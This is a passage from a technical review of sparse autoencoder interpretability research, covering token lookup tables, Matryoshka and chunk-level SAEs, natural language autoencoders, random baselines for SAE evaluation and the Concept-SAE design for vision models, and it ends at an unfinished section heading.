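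Common words and short phrases appear in training text far more often than any particular context, so they count for more in the average error, which adds to the bias. *Tokenized SAEs* reports that many latents in public SAEs fire almost exclusively on a single token.

Latents that detect specific tokens can be valid, since anyone can check whether a token is "the", but they leave fewer active latents for meaning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Token Scale* that wording, formatting and meaning all compete for the same limited number of active latents. A latent that seems to represent backtracking in an argument may just respond to the word "wait". It would then fire on a request to wait by the entrance and miss a passage in which someone finds the road blocked and tries another route.

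*Tokenized SAEs* adds a lookup table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The decoder adds the current token's vector to the reconstruction, so the latents no longer have to store the token's identity. This improved reconstruction at the same L0. In one layer of Pythia-1.4B, the damage to the model's predictions fell from 0.076 to 0.045. The latents also became less tied to single words. On a scale from 1 (single words) to 5 (deep meaning), the average rating for TopK latents rose from 1.7 to 3.0, although only 20 latents of each kind were rated. Fidelity and meaning improved together because the table removed one source of conflict between them. However, the new SAEs generally had more latents that never fired.

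### Matryoshka training

Labels can keep general latents from becoming inactive, but Matryoshka training can do this without labels because the first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own. Suppose that the smallest group contains the animal latent but not the dog latent. On a photograph of a dog, this group's squared error is 2 if the animal latent is inactive and 1 if it fires at strength 1. With λ = 0.1, keeping it inactive reduces the sparsity penalties over both groups by only about 0.16, so absorption no longer lowers the training loss.

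The grouping also increases hedging, because the smallest group is in effect a very narrow SAE. If it has only one latent for "animal" and "dog", its best direction is the tilted one from the hedging example. Chanin and colleagues point out that, in the encoder, absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent, while hedging adds it. They therefore gave the smaller groups less weight in the loss, so that the two errors would partly cancel. In a synthetic example with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave almost exactly the right latents.

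They also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with five nested groups, from 128 to 32,768 latents. Giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on tests of feature splitting and of detecting concepts from a few latents. Absorption also stayed low. Heavier weights on the smaller groups did better on one test of removing unwanted concepts, a result they could not fully explain. They also show that the weighting is a compromise, because a single weight cannot always cancel both errors for every latent.

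### Chunk-level SAEs

Matryoshka training still reconstructs one token at a time. Wang and colleagues instead average the activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 consecutive tokens and give the whole chunk one sparse code. A related design, the turn-averaged SAE in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), averages over a turn of a conversation. For two neighbouring chunks, A and B, from the same document, Wang and colleagues compare three objectives:

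- *Mean-Chunk* encodes the average activation of A and reconstructs that same average.
- *Cross-Chunk* encodes the average of A and predicts the average of B, and vice versa.
- *Joint-Chunk* uses its full code to reconstruct A and the first half of its latents to predict B.

The language model processes chunks A and B separately, so A's activations contain no information from B. With averaging alone, a code can still lower the loss by recording wording that remains in the average. Training the code to predict the neighbouring chunk makes recording wording less useful, because two passages about the same event may share a subject but few words.

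Wang and colleagues trained all three autoencoders on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with 65,536 latents and an average of 128 active. Mean-Chunk explained 93.8% of the variance in chunk averages. Predicting a neighbouring chunk is much harder. Even a network with no sparsity limit explained only 67.7% of the variance, and Cross-Chunk came close to that. Raising the neighbour's weight in Joint-Chunk's loss from 0.25 to 1.5 reduced the variance it explained in its own chunk from 92.6% to 89.7%. It also slightly reduced the variance explained in the neighbour, from 67.0% to 66.2%.

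These figures can't be compared with the explained variance of a token-level SAE, because the targets differ. All three designs also discard the differences between tokens within a chunk, so their output can't replace the individual activations in a running model. This rules out the usual test, which measures how much that replacement increases the model's loss.

In return, the latents were more often about meaning. A language model judged 1,000 random latents from each SAE and counted a latent as high-level if at least six of ten texts that strongly activated it shared a concept that no simple rule about wording could explain. The model counted 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's latents as high-level, compared with 17.2% of BatchTopK's. Another test used the SAE's code for one passage to find another from the same document among 749 candidates, with little overlap in vocabulary. Cross-Chunk ranked the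 right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE.

The largest gap was on backtracking. When passages contained backtracking but none of the usual cue words, Mean-Chunk detected 66% of them and the token-level SAEs less than 5%. But this test was especially hard for the token-level SAEs, because rewriting the passages had removed the words that activated their latents. On the original reasoning passages, a token-level SAE had the highest recall overall. The retrieval result is better evidence because every method was tested on the same texts, which had not been tailored to one method's weaknesses.

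### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sparse code with written text. One language model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in words, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Because the code is already in English, there are no latents to name.

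Both models start as copies of the model under study. Anthropic researchers first train them on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which brings explained variance to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to use them. This raises explained variance to 0.6–0.8.

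The reconstruction error contains no term for truth or readability. In some early runs that did not start from summaries, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as explained variance increased. Starting from summaries and penalizing excessive drift has prevented this so far. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction, so they were probably not a private code.

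The descriptions can be useful. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

But the descriptions contain many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about its details, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, and the quality of the writing declined. The method also takes a lot of compute, as it generates about 500 tokens for every activation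 it explains.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a sharper conflict in Qwen2.5-7B. During reinforcement learning, explained variance rose from 0.61 to 0.70, but the share of claims that a judge model found true of the text fell from 21% to 7.6%. In a second run, Claude's initial summaries were deliberately false. The autoencoder from that run still reached an explained variance of 0.68, although only 0.7% of its claims were true.

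One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly. An autoencoder whose initial summaries described only the end of the text reached 0.67, so this part of the description seems to contribute most to the reconstruction. Token-level SAEs have a similar bias towards wording. False claims could also follow a pattern that the reconstructor learns to decode.

These experiments used one small model and relatively little data, and Anthropic's larger autoencoders do better. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder's explained variance was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen autoencoder.

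## Tests against known features and random baselines

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real model to check an SAE's latents against. Researchers instead build artificial activations from features they chose themselves and count how many an SAE recovers, or they compare a trained SAE with a partly random one and see whether the usual scores differ.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs against both known features and random baselines. In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, they concluded that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". Their results give much better support to the narrower conclusion in the abstract listed for the ICML 2026 conference, which is that current metrics aren't enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

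### Recovering known features

For the synthetic test, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the known features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these, at strengths that varied around 1. In one version, every feature was active on 0.6% of inputs. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 3 in a million, because feature frequencies in real models also seem to vary widely. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, and the average number active matched the average number of active features, so the SAEs were neither too narrow nor too sparse. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

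| SAE type | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

When the features were equally frequent, the BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. When the frequencies were uneven, the three weaker types explained about 71% of the variance. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance while recovering almost none of the features.

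TopK succeeded with equal frequencies, so the problem was solvable. The other types share its basic objective, so they must have failed because of how they choose their active latents or how their training went. It is surprising that TopK did better than BatchTopK, because the number of active features varies from input to input and, of the two, only BatchTopK can adapt to that. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's simpler rule is more stable in this setting, but they did not test this explanation.

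Recovery was concentrated among the most frequent features, so TopK's 43% covers a much larger share of feature occurrences. If the recovered features were exactly the most frequent ones, TopK's 43% would account for about 99% of all the times any feature was active, and BatchTopK's 9% would account for about 59%. TopK therefore missed very little of what typically happens in these data, although it missed most of the rare features.

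This test also packs an unusually large number of features, 3,200, into 100 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.1. With 20 features active at strength 1, these overlaps typically add up to a reading of about ±0.45 along the direction of an absent feature. By chance, about 40 of the 3,180 absent features would then give a reading of 1 or more, as high as a feature that is present. This will make it hard for one-step encoders to tell which features are present.

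Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and less crowded test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies like "animal" and "dog". They measured crowding as the average cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour. The average is about 0.15 in their benchmark, which they estimate would also be the value for a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, it is about 0.36.

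No SAE recovered all the true features here either. Matryoshka SAEs best matched the features' directions and when they fired, with average F1 peaking at about 0.88, but they reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, had the best reconstructions but matched the features badly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well. This is probably because many wrong combinations happen to fit an activation in a crowded space, and a more thorough search finds more of them.

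Korznikov and colleagues tested their own set of four SAE types on the same benchmark, at two sparsity levels each, and got different results. TopK again recovered features best, and Matryoshka came last in both recovery and reconstruction at each level. Reconstruction was a good guide to recovery in this comparison, since ranking the eight SAEs by explained variance gives almost the same order as ranking them by recovery, with only two close neighbours swapped. The two groups used different training settings and different measures of recovery, so an SAE's score on a synthetic test seems to depend as much on how it was trained as on its type.

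### Freezing parts of the SAE

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while restricting what some of them could learn:

- *Frozen decoder*: the latents' directions stay at random values, and the encoder learns.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's weights stay at random values, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The encoder learns freely.

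They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs of the same size on reconstruction, automated explanation scores, probing and editing. The probing test picks the latent whose average value differs most between texts with and without a concept, and trains a classifier on that latent alone. The editing test, called RAVEL, replaces some of one word's latent values with another word's. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

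In the headline results, the baselines come close to the trained SAEs on everything. They score 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these figures come from different baselines. Here are the BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 active latents:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
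|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. The soft-frozen SAE matches it on editing but is worse at probing. The SAE with a frozen decoder is much worse at editing, though it comes close on probing with one latent. The gaps in probing grow when the classifier can use five latents.

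The frozen decoder in the table already reflected something about the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. When the directions were drawn uniformly instead, explained variance fell to 0.430 and one-latent probing to 0.669.

The other layers add little evidence on editing, because a baseline that ties with the fully trained SAEs there has only matched SAEs that could hardly edit anything. Those SAEs scored just 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma and 0.53 at layer 16 of Llama. An edit that never changes anything averages 0.5, because it always fails to make the intended change and always leaves the other facts alone.

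### How random is a soft-frozen latent?

The soft-frozen baseline has the best reconstruction and editing scores of the three, so the argument depends heavily on it. Korznikov and colleagues designed it after tracking an ordinary JumpReLU SAE during training. After 5% of training, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved. They suspected that SAEs mostly improve by making small adjustments to random directions, without discovering new ones.

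They also calculated that the chance of a given feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 random starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They infer that the baseline's good scores can't come from learning meaningful directions.

The calculation shows that a soft-frozen latent can't point exactly at an arbitrary feature. It can still point a good part of the way there. Let r be the random start and f the true feature, both of length one. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, they will be almost perpendicular. Now consider the latent

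d = 0.8r + 0.6f

This also has length one. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with r, so it obeys the restriction, and 0.6 with f. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 shows a great deal of learning. The SAE can get even closer to f by combining latents. If two latents with different random starts each have a similarity of 0.6 with f, their sum has a similarity of about 0.73, because the random parts are perpendicular while the learned parts add up. For comparison, Peng and colleagues accepted 0.7 as a match between two SAEs.

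A soft-frozen SAE therefore still learns, within limits, so its good scores can't establish that learning is unnecessary. The scores do show that an SAE can perform well on editing without any latent being very close to a true feature. The editing test makes this easier because it trains a mask to select which latents to swap, and the mask can select a useful combination even if no single latent represents "country".

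### Matching the baseline to the test

The fully frozen baselines avoid this problem, but the unfrozen half of each SAE still learns. Whether that half affects the score depends on the test. Probing and explanation scores measure only the encoder. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that every latent had the wrong one. Its probing and explanation scores stayed the same, while its editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

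A frozen decoder is therefore a poor baseline for probing, because probing tests the encoder, which is still trained. The frozen encoder is the right comparison, and in layer 12 of Gemma the trained SAE clearly beat it, scoring 0.721 against 0.638 with one latent and 0.849 against 0.731 with five. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had explanation scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. In editing, where the decoder matters too, the trained SAE clearly beat the frozen decoder, scoring 0.720 against 0.554.

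The random encoder still scored well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to chance matches in a very large dictionary. An SAE can therefore achieve most of the trained SAE's score of 0.72 without learning when its features should fire.

Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks is the nearest thing to a published reply. It includes an SAE with random weights throughout, apart from a threshold tuned to give the right number of active latents. This SAE scored well below the trained one on all six tests:

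| Test | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Explanation score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

These results are consistent with those of Korznikov and colleagues, whose baselines all learn something. But the results rule out the stronger reading that the standard tests can't distinguish a trained SAE from a random one. Chanin warns that someone who saw only the random SAE's probing score might mistake it for a weak but meaningful SAE.

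For the audit, Chanin also ran each test five times on one SAE with different random seeds, and calculated how large a difference between two single runs must be to stand out from random variation. For one-latent probing, the threshold is 0.035, so the headline gap of 0.03 is too small to show whether trained SAEs are better. For five latents, the trained SAE's lead of 0.05 over the best baseline exceeds the threshold of 0.012. These thresholds come from a different SAE, so they are only a rough guide.

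Chanin then used the synthetic benchmark to evaluate the tests themselves. Across 35 trained SAEs and a few controls, probing scores generally rose with true feature recovery, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for features that the SAEs had room to learn. But the easiest version of the probing test barely distinguished the trained SAEs, since nearly all of them scored above 0.99 although their true recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A test of removing unwanted correlations did worse, ranking 11 trained SAEs above a perfect one that Chanin had built from the true features.

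### Transformers with random weights

Another baseline randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, comparing the trained models with several random versions. One version was the model before any training. Two others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, one throughout the model and the other everywhere except in the vectors that represent the input and output tokens.

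Automated explanation scores were calculated for 100 latents from each SAE. In many settings, SAEs for random models scored about as well as SAEs for trained ones, and the gap was smaller in large models than in small ones. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. The change in the model's loss when the SAE is added, which is usually reported as well, isn't a useful measure for random models because they predict text very badly with or without the SAE.

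This is probably because even a random network preserves some of the structure of its input. Every occurrence of "river" starts with the same vector, and the random layers turn it into a similar vector each time. An SAE can then learn a latent that fires on "river", and the description "the word river" will be correct. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector at every occurrence, and the descriptions then did no better than chance.

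Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, and found a difference between trained and random models that did not appear in the average scores. The spread grew with depth in trained models, which fits the idea that later layers contain more abstract features. In random models it stayed low, so most latents responded to one or a few tokens.

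The labels in the random models could still be accurate, since a latent can have good recall and precision for "river" in a network that has learned nothing about rivers. The study casts doubt on using an accurate label to infer what the network has learned. How often that inference fails may depend on the data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts are less likely to be visible in the input as rare, separate items.

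### Decoys for individual latents

Random baselines test a whole SAE, but researchers usually want to know which latents match a concept by more than chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tries to limit false positives with knockoffs, which are artificial decoy variables.

Enkhbayar took the 512 most active latents from an SAE for Pythia-70M and recorded their values on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The procedure has four steps:

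1. Generate a decoy for each latent. It should have the same correlations with the other latents as the real one does, but its construction makes no use of the labels.
2. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that favours small weights.
3. Score each latent by W, the size of its weight minus the size of its decoy's weight.
4. Select every latent with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

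(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

A latent that adds nothing to the prediction should score below its decoy as often as above it. The number of latents that score far below their decoys therefore estimates how many scored far above them by chance. With a margin of t = 0.158, Enkhbayar selected 129 latents, so no more than 11 can have scored that far below their decoys.

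If the assumptions hold, false discoveries will make up at most 10% of the selection on average over many repetitions. That doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of these 129 are false, as Enkhbayar writes. The main assumption, that a latent and its decoy are statistically interchangeable, is also doubtful because Enkhbayar generated the decoys from a normal distribution. SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero, so many decoys will look quite unlike their latents.

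Enkhbayar also concludes that the remaining 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal. The method can't show this, because it limits false positives but not false negatives. It could miss a relevant latent because the effect was too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences, or because another latent carried the same information. Strongly negative scores don't identify "misleading" latents either, since some will occur by chance.

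Even a perfect version of the method would not establish what a latent represents, because it tests whether the latent helps to predict sentiment once the other latents are taken into account. The highest-scoring latent fired on 74% of the sentences, so it can hardly be a precise detector of either positive or negative reviews.

### What a pass or a failure shows

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap on each test separately. That is a sensible minimum, but a gap is informative only if the baseline lacks what the researcher claims the SAE has learned. Testing a claim about when latents fire requires a random encoder, testing one about their directions requires a random decoder, and testing one about what the language model has learned requires a language model with random weights.

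An SAE that fails to beat the right baseline may still have useful latents, but its score is not evidence for the claim it was meant to support, as with the accurate labels in random transformers. Beating the baseline shows that training contributed something, but not what it contributed. An SAE whose "dog" latent also fires on leashes could still beat every baseline.

Synthetic tests can check whether an SAE recovers the true features, but only in data that someone has designed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE has little hope in real models if it fails on data where every feature is a single direction by construction. That is reasonable for problems such as correlated features, which real models probably have too. The argument is less convincing for judging a whole type of SAE, because Matryoshka SAEs came first in one group's runs and last in another's on the same benchmark.

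## Concept-SAE: supervised concept tokens beside free tokens

Concept-SAE, a design for vision models, assigns a token to each concept on a list before training begins. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) train these tokens using labels from other AI models and add 36 free tokens to capture whatever the list leaves out. They posted the paper in September 2025 and revised it in June 2026. A researcher who wants to know how an image classifier handles beards can use this design to train a token for beards. With an ordinary SAE, the researcher would have to look through the images that activate each latent most strongly and hope that one of the latents is about beards.

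### Earlier ways to tie a unit to a concept

The simplest concept token is a single number, as in a CBM. One number can record that a beard is present, but not its position or colour. Hybrid CBMs add unlabelled units beside the labelled ones to hold this other information, much like free tokens beside concept tokens. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) found that correcting a wrong concept by hand worked much less well in hybrid CBMs, probably because the unlabelled units pass on information that the correction doesn't change.

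Their alternative, the concept embedding model, has no unlabelled units and gives each concept more room instead. For each concept, it computes a vector c⁺ for "present", a vector c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. It then passes on a mixture of the two vectors:

c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

If the model gives a beard a probability p of 0.1 but a person can see one, the person sets p to 1, which replaces 0.1c⁺ + 0.9c⁻ with c⁺. Training jointly reduces errors in p and in the final classification.

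Concept embedding models can classify about as well as ordinary networks, but Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that this accuracy depends little on the named concepts. Training compares each concept's predicted probability p with a label but doesn't directly constrain the concept vectors, so they can hold any amount of other information as long as the model can still compute p from them. On the CUB bird images, removing up to 90% of the labelled concepts left accuracy almost unchanged.

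This is a form of leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one kind, task leakage, as occurring when a concept's representation has more mutual information with the final answer than the true concept label does. For example, a beard vector should help predict a person's gender, but if it predicts gender better than the true beard label does, it must contain other information. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger supervision removed leaked information from the probabilities but increased the information about other concepts in the vectors.

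Ding and colleagues try to avoid both problems by supervising both outputs of each concept token and adding the free tokens only after the concept tokens are fixed.

### Labels, then concept tokens, then free tokens

The language model GPT-4o first generates a list of concepts for each dataset. A vision-language model then labels each concept as present (S = 1) or absent (S = 0) in each image. A segmentation model outlines the concept to produce a mask M, which is set to blank if S = 0.

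Training has three stages. Write h for the activation of one layer over a whole image. In the first stage, an encoder called the *concept tokenizer* turns h into a separate vector for each concept, and computes two outputs from that vector. One is a score s between 0 and 1 for whether the concept is present. The other is a map m of where it is. The loss is:

L₁ = ‖S − s‖² + ‖M − m‖² + 0.1 ‖W_merge‖₁

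The first two terms compare the score and the map with the labels. W_merge holds the weights that combine evidence from different channels or patches of h. The third term encourages each concept to depend on only a few of those channels or patches.

In the second stage, the tokenizer is frozen and a decoder called the *concept aggregator* learns to rebuild h. It multiplies each map by its score, so that absent concepts drop out, and passes the result through a small network. A final layer with weights W_aggr then writes each concept's contribution back into the activation. If ĥ_c is the rebuilt activation, the loss is:

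L₂ = ‖ĥ_c − h‖² + α ‖W_aggr‖₁ + β KL(W_merge ‖ W_aggr)

The KL term converts both sets of weights into proportions, then encourages a concept to contribute to the same channels or patches that the tokenizer used to detect it. In the first version of the paper, α is 1 and β is 0.01. The revision lists these two terms in one order in its equation and the opposite order in its text, so it is unclear which weight applies to which term.

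In the third stage, a second encoder and decoder learn the free tokens. They have the same architecture but no labels. Their reconstruction, ĥ_f, is added to that of the concept tokens, which no longer change:

L₃ = ‖ĥ_f + ĥ_c − h‖² + ‖t‖₁

Here t is the output of the free encoder, and the second term is the usual sparsity penalty.

The order matters because a tokenizer that kept learning in the second stage could lower the reconstruction error by encoding extra information, such as the colour of a beard, in its scores and maps. If the free tokens were trained alongside the aggregator, they might reconstruct most of the activation and leave little for the concept tokens to reconstruct.

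Freezing the tokenizer doesn't rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier evidence that CBMs trained in sequence leak about as much as those trained all at once. The second stage learns from soft scores and can exploit any extra information in them. A beard score of 0.7 instead of 0.9 might reflect poor lighting, and the aggregator could use that difference to rebuild other parts of the activation. Concept-SAE has an advantage over most CBMs because none of its stages trains on the final answer, so nothing in the losses directly encourages the beard token to store information about gender.

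Concept-SAE differs from an ordinary SAE in two further ways. First, each token consists of a score and a map, and the aggregator combines them non-linearly, so the beard token has no single direction to compare with a linear probe. Second, there are only 36 free tokens. *ConceptScope* (2025), which uses an ordinary SAE to study bias in image datasets, describes SAEs with 16 or 32 times as many latents as the activation has entries. For an activation with 1,024 entries, that would be 16,384 or 32,768 latents. Comparing the counts directly exaggerates the difference, since each free token has a map as well as a score, but 36 is still few separate things to discover in a dataset like ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

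Ding and colleagues write that adding concept tokens does not diminish what the free tokens can capture. Their evidence is four free tokens they found by manual search, each illustrated with the eight images that activated it most. These examples show that some free tokens look meaningful, but not how many do, or whether the same capacity would have yielded more of them without the concept tokens.

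### Setting "beard" to zero

Consider a photograph of a bearded man and a ResNet-18, a small image network, trained to predict gender on the CelebA collection of celebrity faces. Suppose that the tokenizer takes the activation from one layer and returns a beard score of 0.95, along with a map that is high around the chin. The edit has three steps:

1. The researcher changes the beard score from 0.95 to 0 and leaves the map and the other concepts alone.
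2. The aggregator multiplies the beard map by 0, which makes it blank, and rebuilds the activation from the remaining concepts.
3. The researcher puts this activation in place of the original, and the rest of the network runs as usual.

If the network relied on the beard, it should become less confident that the photograph shows a man.

Adding a beard is harder because the training mask for an absent concept is blank, so the map for a clean-shaven face should be close to zero everywhere. Raising the score from 0.05 to 1 makes the multiplied map 20 times stronger, but it may still be faint. The edit can amplify traces of a beard that the tokenizer has already detected, but it cannot create a new one.

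Ding and colleagues edited the concept scores of faces whose gender the network had predicted wrongly. They raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1 for men classified as women, and lowered both to 0 for women classified as men. The edits corrected predictions in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). They worked well at both shallow and deep layers in the ResNet, but worked better at deeper layers in the ViT.

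The researchers used the right answers to choose the direction of each edit. Raising the same scores on every face classified as a woman's might correct the misclassified men, but it could also cause the network to misclassify women it had classified correctly. The experiment therefore shows that the edits can control the output, but it doesn't provide a way to repair the network when nobody knows the right answer.

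It also leaves open whether the edit changed the beard in particular. Suppose a layer records whether a face is a man's but nothing about beards, and 40% of the men in the data have beards. The beard score with the lowest squared error is then 0.4 for every man and 0 for every woman. The aggregator would learn to rebuild "man" from this score, so raising it to 1 would push the network towards "male". One could rule this out by checking that the score separates bearded men from clean-shaven men. It would also help to know how often predictions change when the network receives the unedited reconstruction, since reconstruction errors can change the answer by themselves.

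Good gender predictions are weak evidence of good concepts. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) trained several CBMs on CelebA with labels from vision-language models. One had an F1 of 0.99 for gender, compared with 0.95 for a CBM trained on human labels. But its average score for predicting the concepts was 0.41, compared with 0.75 for the CBM trained on human labels.

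The first version of *Concept-SAE* presented edits like these as causal probing, and its conclusion looked forward to interpretability as an "active, causal science". The revision more modestly presents them as a test of controllability, and its title describes a "controllable and invertible concept interface". "Controllable" fits the evidence better than "causal", because these edits, like steering with a latent, don't show that the network normally uses the concept. "Invertible" is still too strong. A black beard and a white beard of the same shape can have the same score and map, and no decoder could then recover from the beard token which beard was in the photograph.

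### Whether the two kinds of token are separate

Ding and colleagues describe the concept tokens and free tokens as two orthogonal components of the activation, but none of the three losses contains a term that enforces this. L₃ adds the two reconstructions and penalises only the error of their sum and the size of the free tokens. The free encoder also takes the whole activation as input, including any information about beards.

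Training in stages provides weak separation. If the aggregator were flexible enough and had no penalties on its weights, the ĥ_c with the lowest squared error would be the average activation for each combination of scores and maps. The residual, h − ĥ_c, would then average zero for every combination, so it would be uncorrelated with the concept scores. The actual aggregator has penalties and limited capacity, so this holds only approximately.

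Even perfect separation of this kind would not keep information about beards out of the free tokens. Suppose half the beards in a dataset of faces are dark and half are light. The concept token accounts for the average beard, which leaves +u for a dark beard, −u for a light one and zero for no beard, where u is some direction in the activation. This remainder averages zero both for faces with beards and for faces without them. But a free token for dark beards and another for light beards would fire only on bearded faces, and together they would identify every beard in the dataset.

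Setting the beard score to zero would then leave the free tokens for beard colour active. Including them in the edited activation would give the network the colour of a beard without the beard, which no real photograph would produce. Leaving out the free tokens would avoid this, but would also remove everything else the concept tokens miss, such as the background and any facial features not on the list. The first version's description of the edit doesn't specify what happens to the free tokens.

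Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found the same problem in hybrid CBMs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* treats such unlabelled channels as a representation shared by all the concepts, which can leak information about each concept and about the final answer. Training a classifier to predict each concept from the free tokens alone would test for this directly in Concept-SAE. If the classifier could detect beards nearly as well as the beard token does, the concept tokens and free tokens would not be separate in any way that matters for editing. Some designs for language models, including AlignSAE, add an explicit penalty for overlap between the two groups.

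### The localisation test

The main quantitative evidence about the content of the concept tokens comes from a test of where they reconstruct the image well. All the concepts for CelebA are parts of the face, so the concept tokens should rebuild the face better than the background. Ding and colleagues measured the error of the concept reconstruction in each region, without the free tokens, and divided one by the other:

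localisation ratio = (error in the background) / (error in the face)

They compared Concept-SAE with a concept embedding model at three layers of ResNet-18:

| Layer | Concept-SAE | Concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.472 | 1.019 |
| 7 | 1.402 | 0.982 |
| 9 | 1.395 | 1.002 |

Concept-SAE's error was therefore about 40–47% higher in the background than in the face, while the concept embedding model reconstructed both about equally well. In one example, the embedding model also reconstructed the text behind a person, which the concept tokens left out.

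This is a real difference, but the comparison favours Concept-SAE because its training data included masks that showed where each concept was, while the concept embedding model received only labels for presence or absence. The embedding model's vectors can also hold any information that helps with the task, which here includes the background. The result shows that training with masks gives the tokens spatial information, which is useful to confirm but not surprising.

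The ratio also doesn't measure how good the reconstruction is. Errors of 1 in the face and 1.4 in the background give a ratio of 1.4, and so do errors of 10 and 14. A method that rebuilt both regions almost perfectly would score about 1 if its small errors were evenly spread. Because the ratio treats the face as one region, it doesn't test whether the beard token represents beards, and it would be the same if the labels of the beard and eye tokens were swapped.

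An ordinary SAE would have been a more informative baseline. The revised paper's first research question mentions standard SAEs, but the experiments do not include one. An SAE trained on individual patches already shows where each latent fires, and *ConceptScope* uses its SAE this way. One could choose the latent that best matches "beard" and compare its map with the concept token's map. If the two were similar, the masks and labels would have added little beyond a name for the latent.

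Ding and colleagues left deeper ResNet layers out of this test because activations there mix information from different parts of the image. That is reasonable, but their other experiments use deeper layers, where there is no evidence that the maps still mark the right places.

### Uncertain scores and adversarial images

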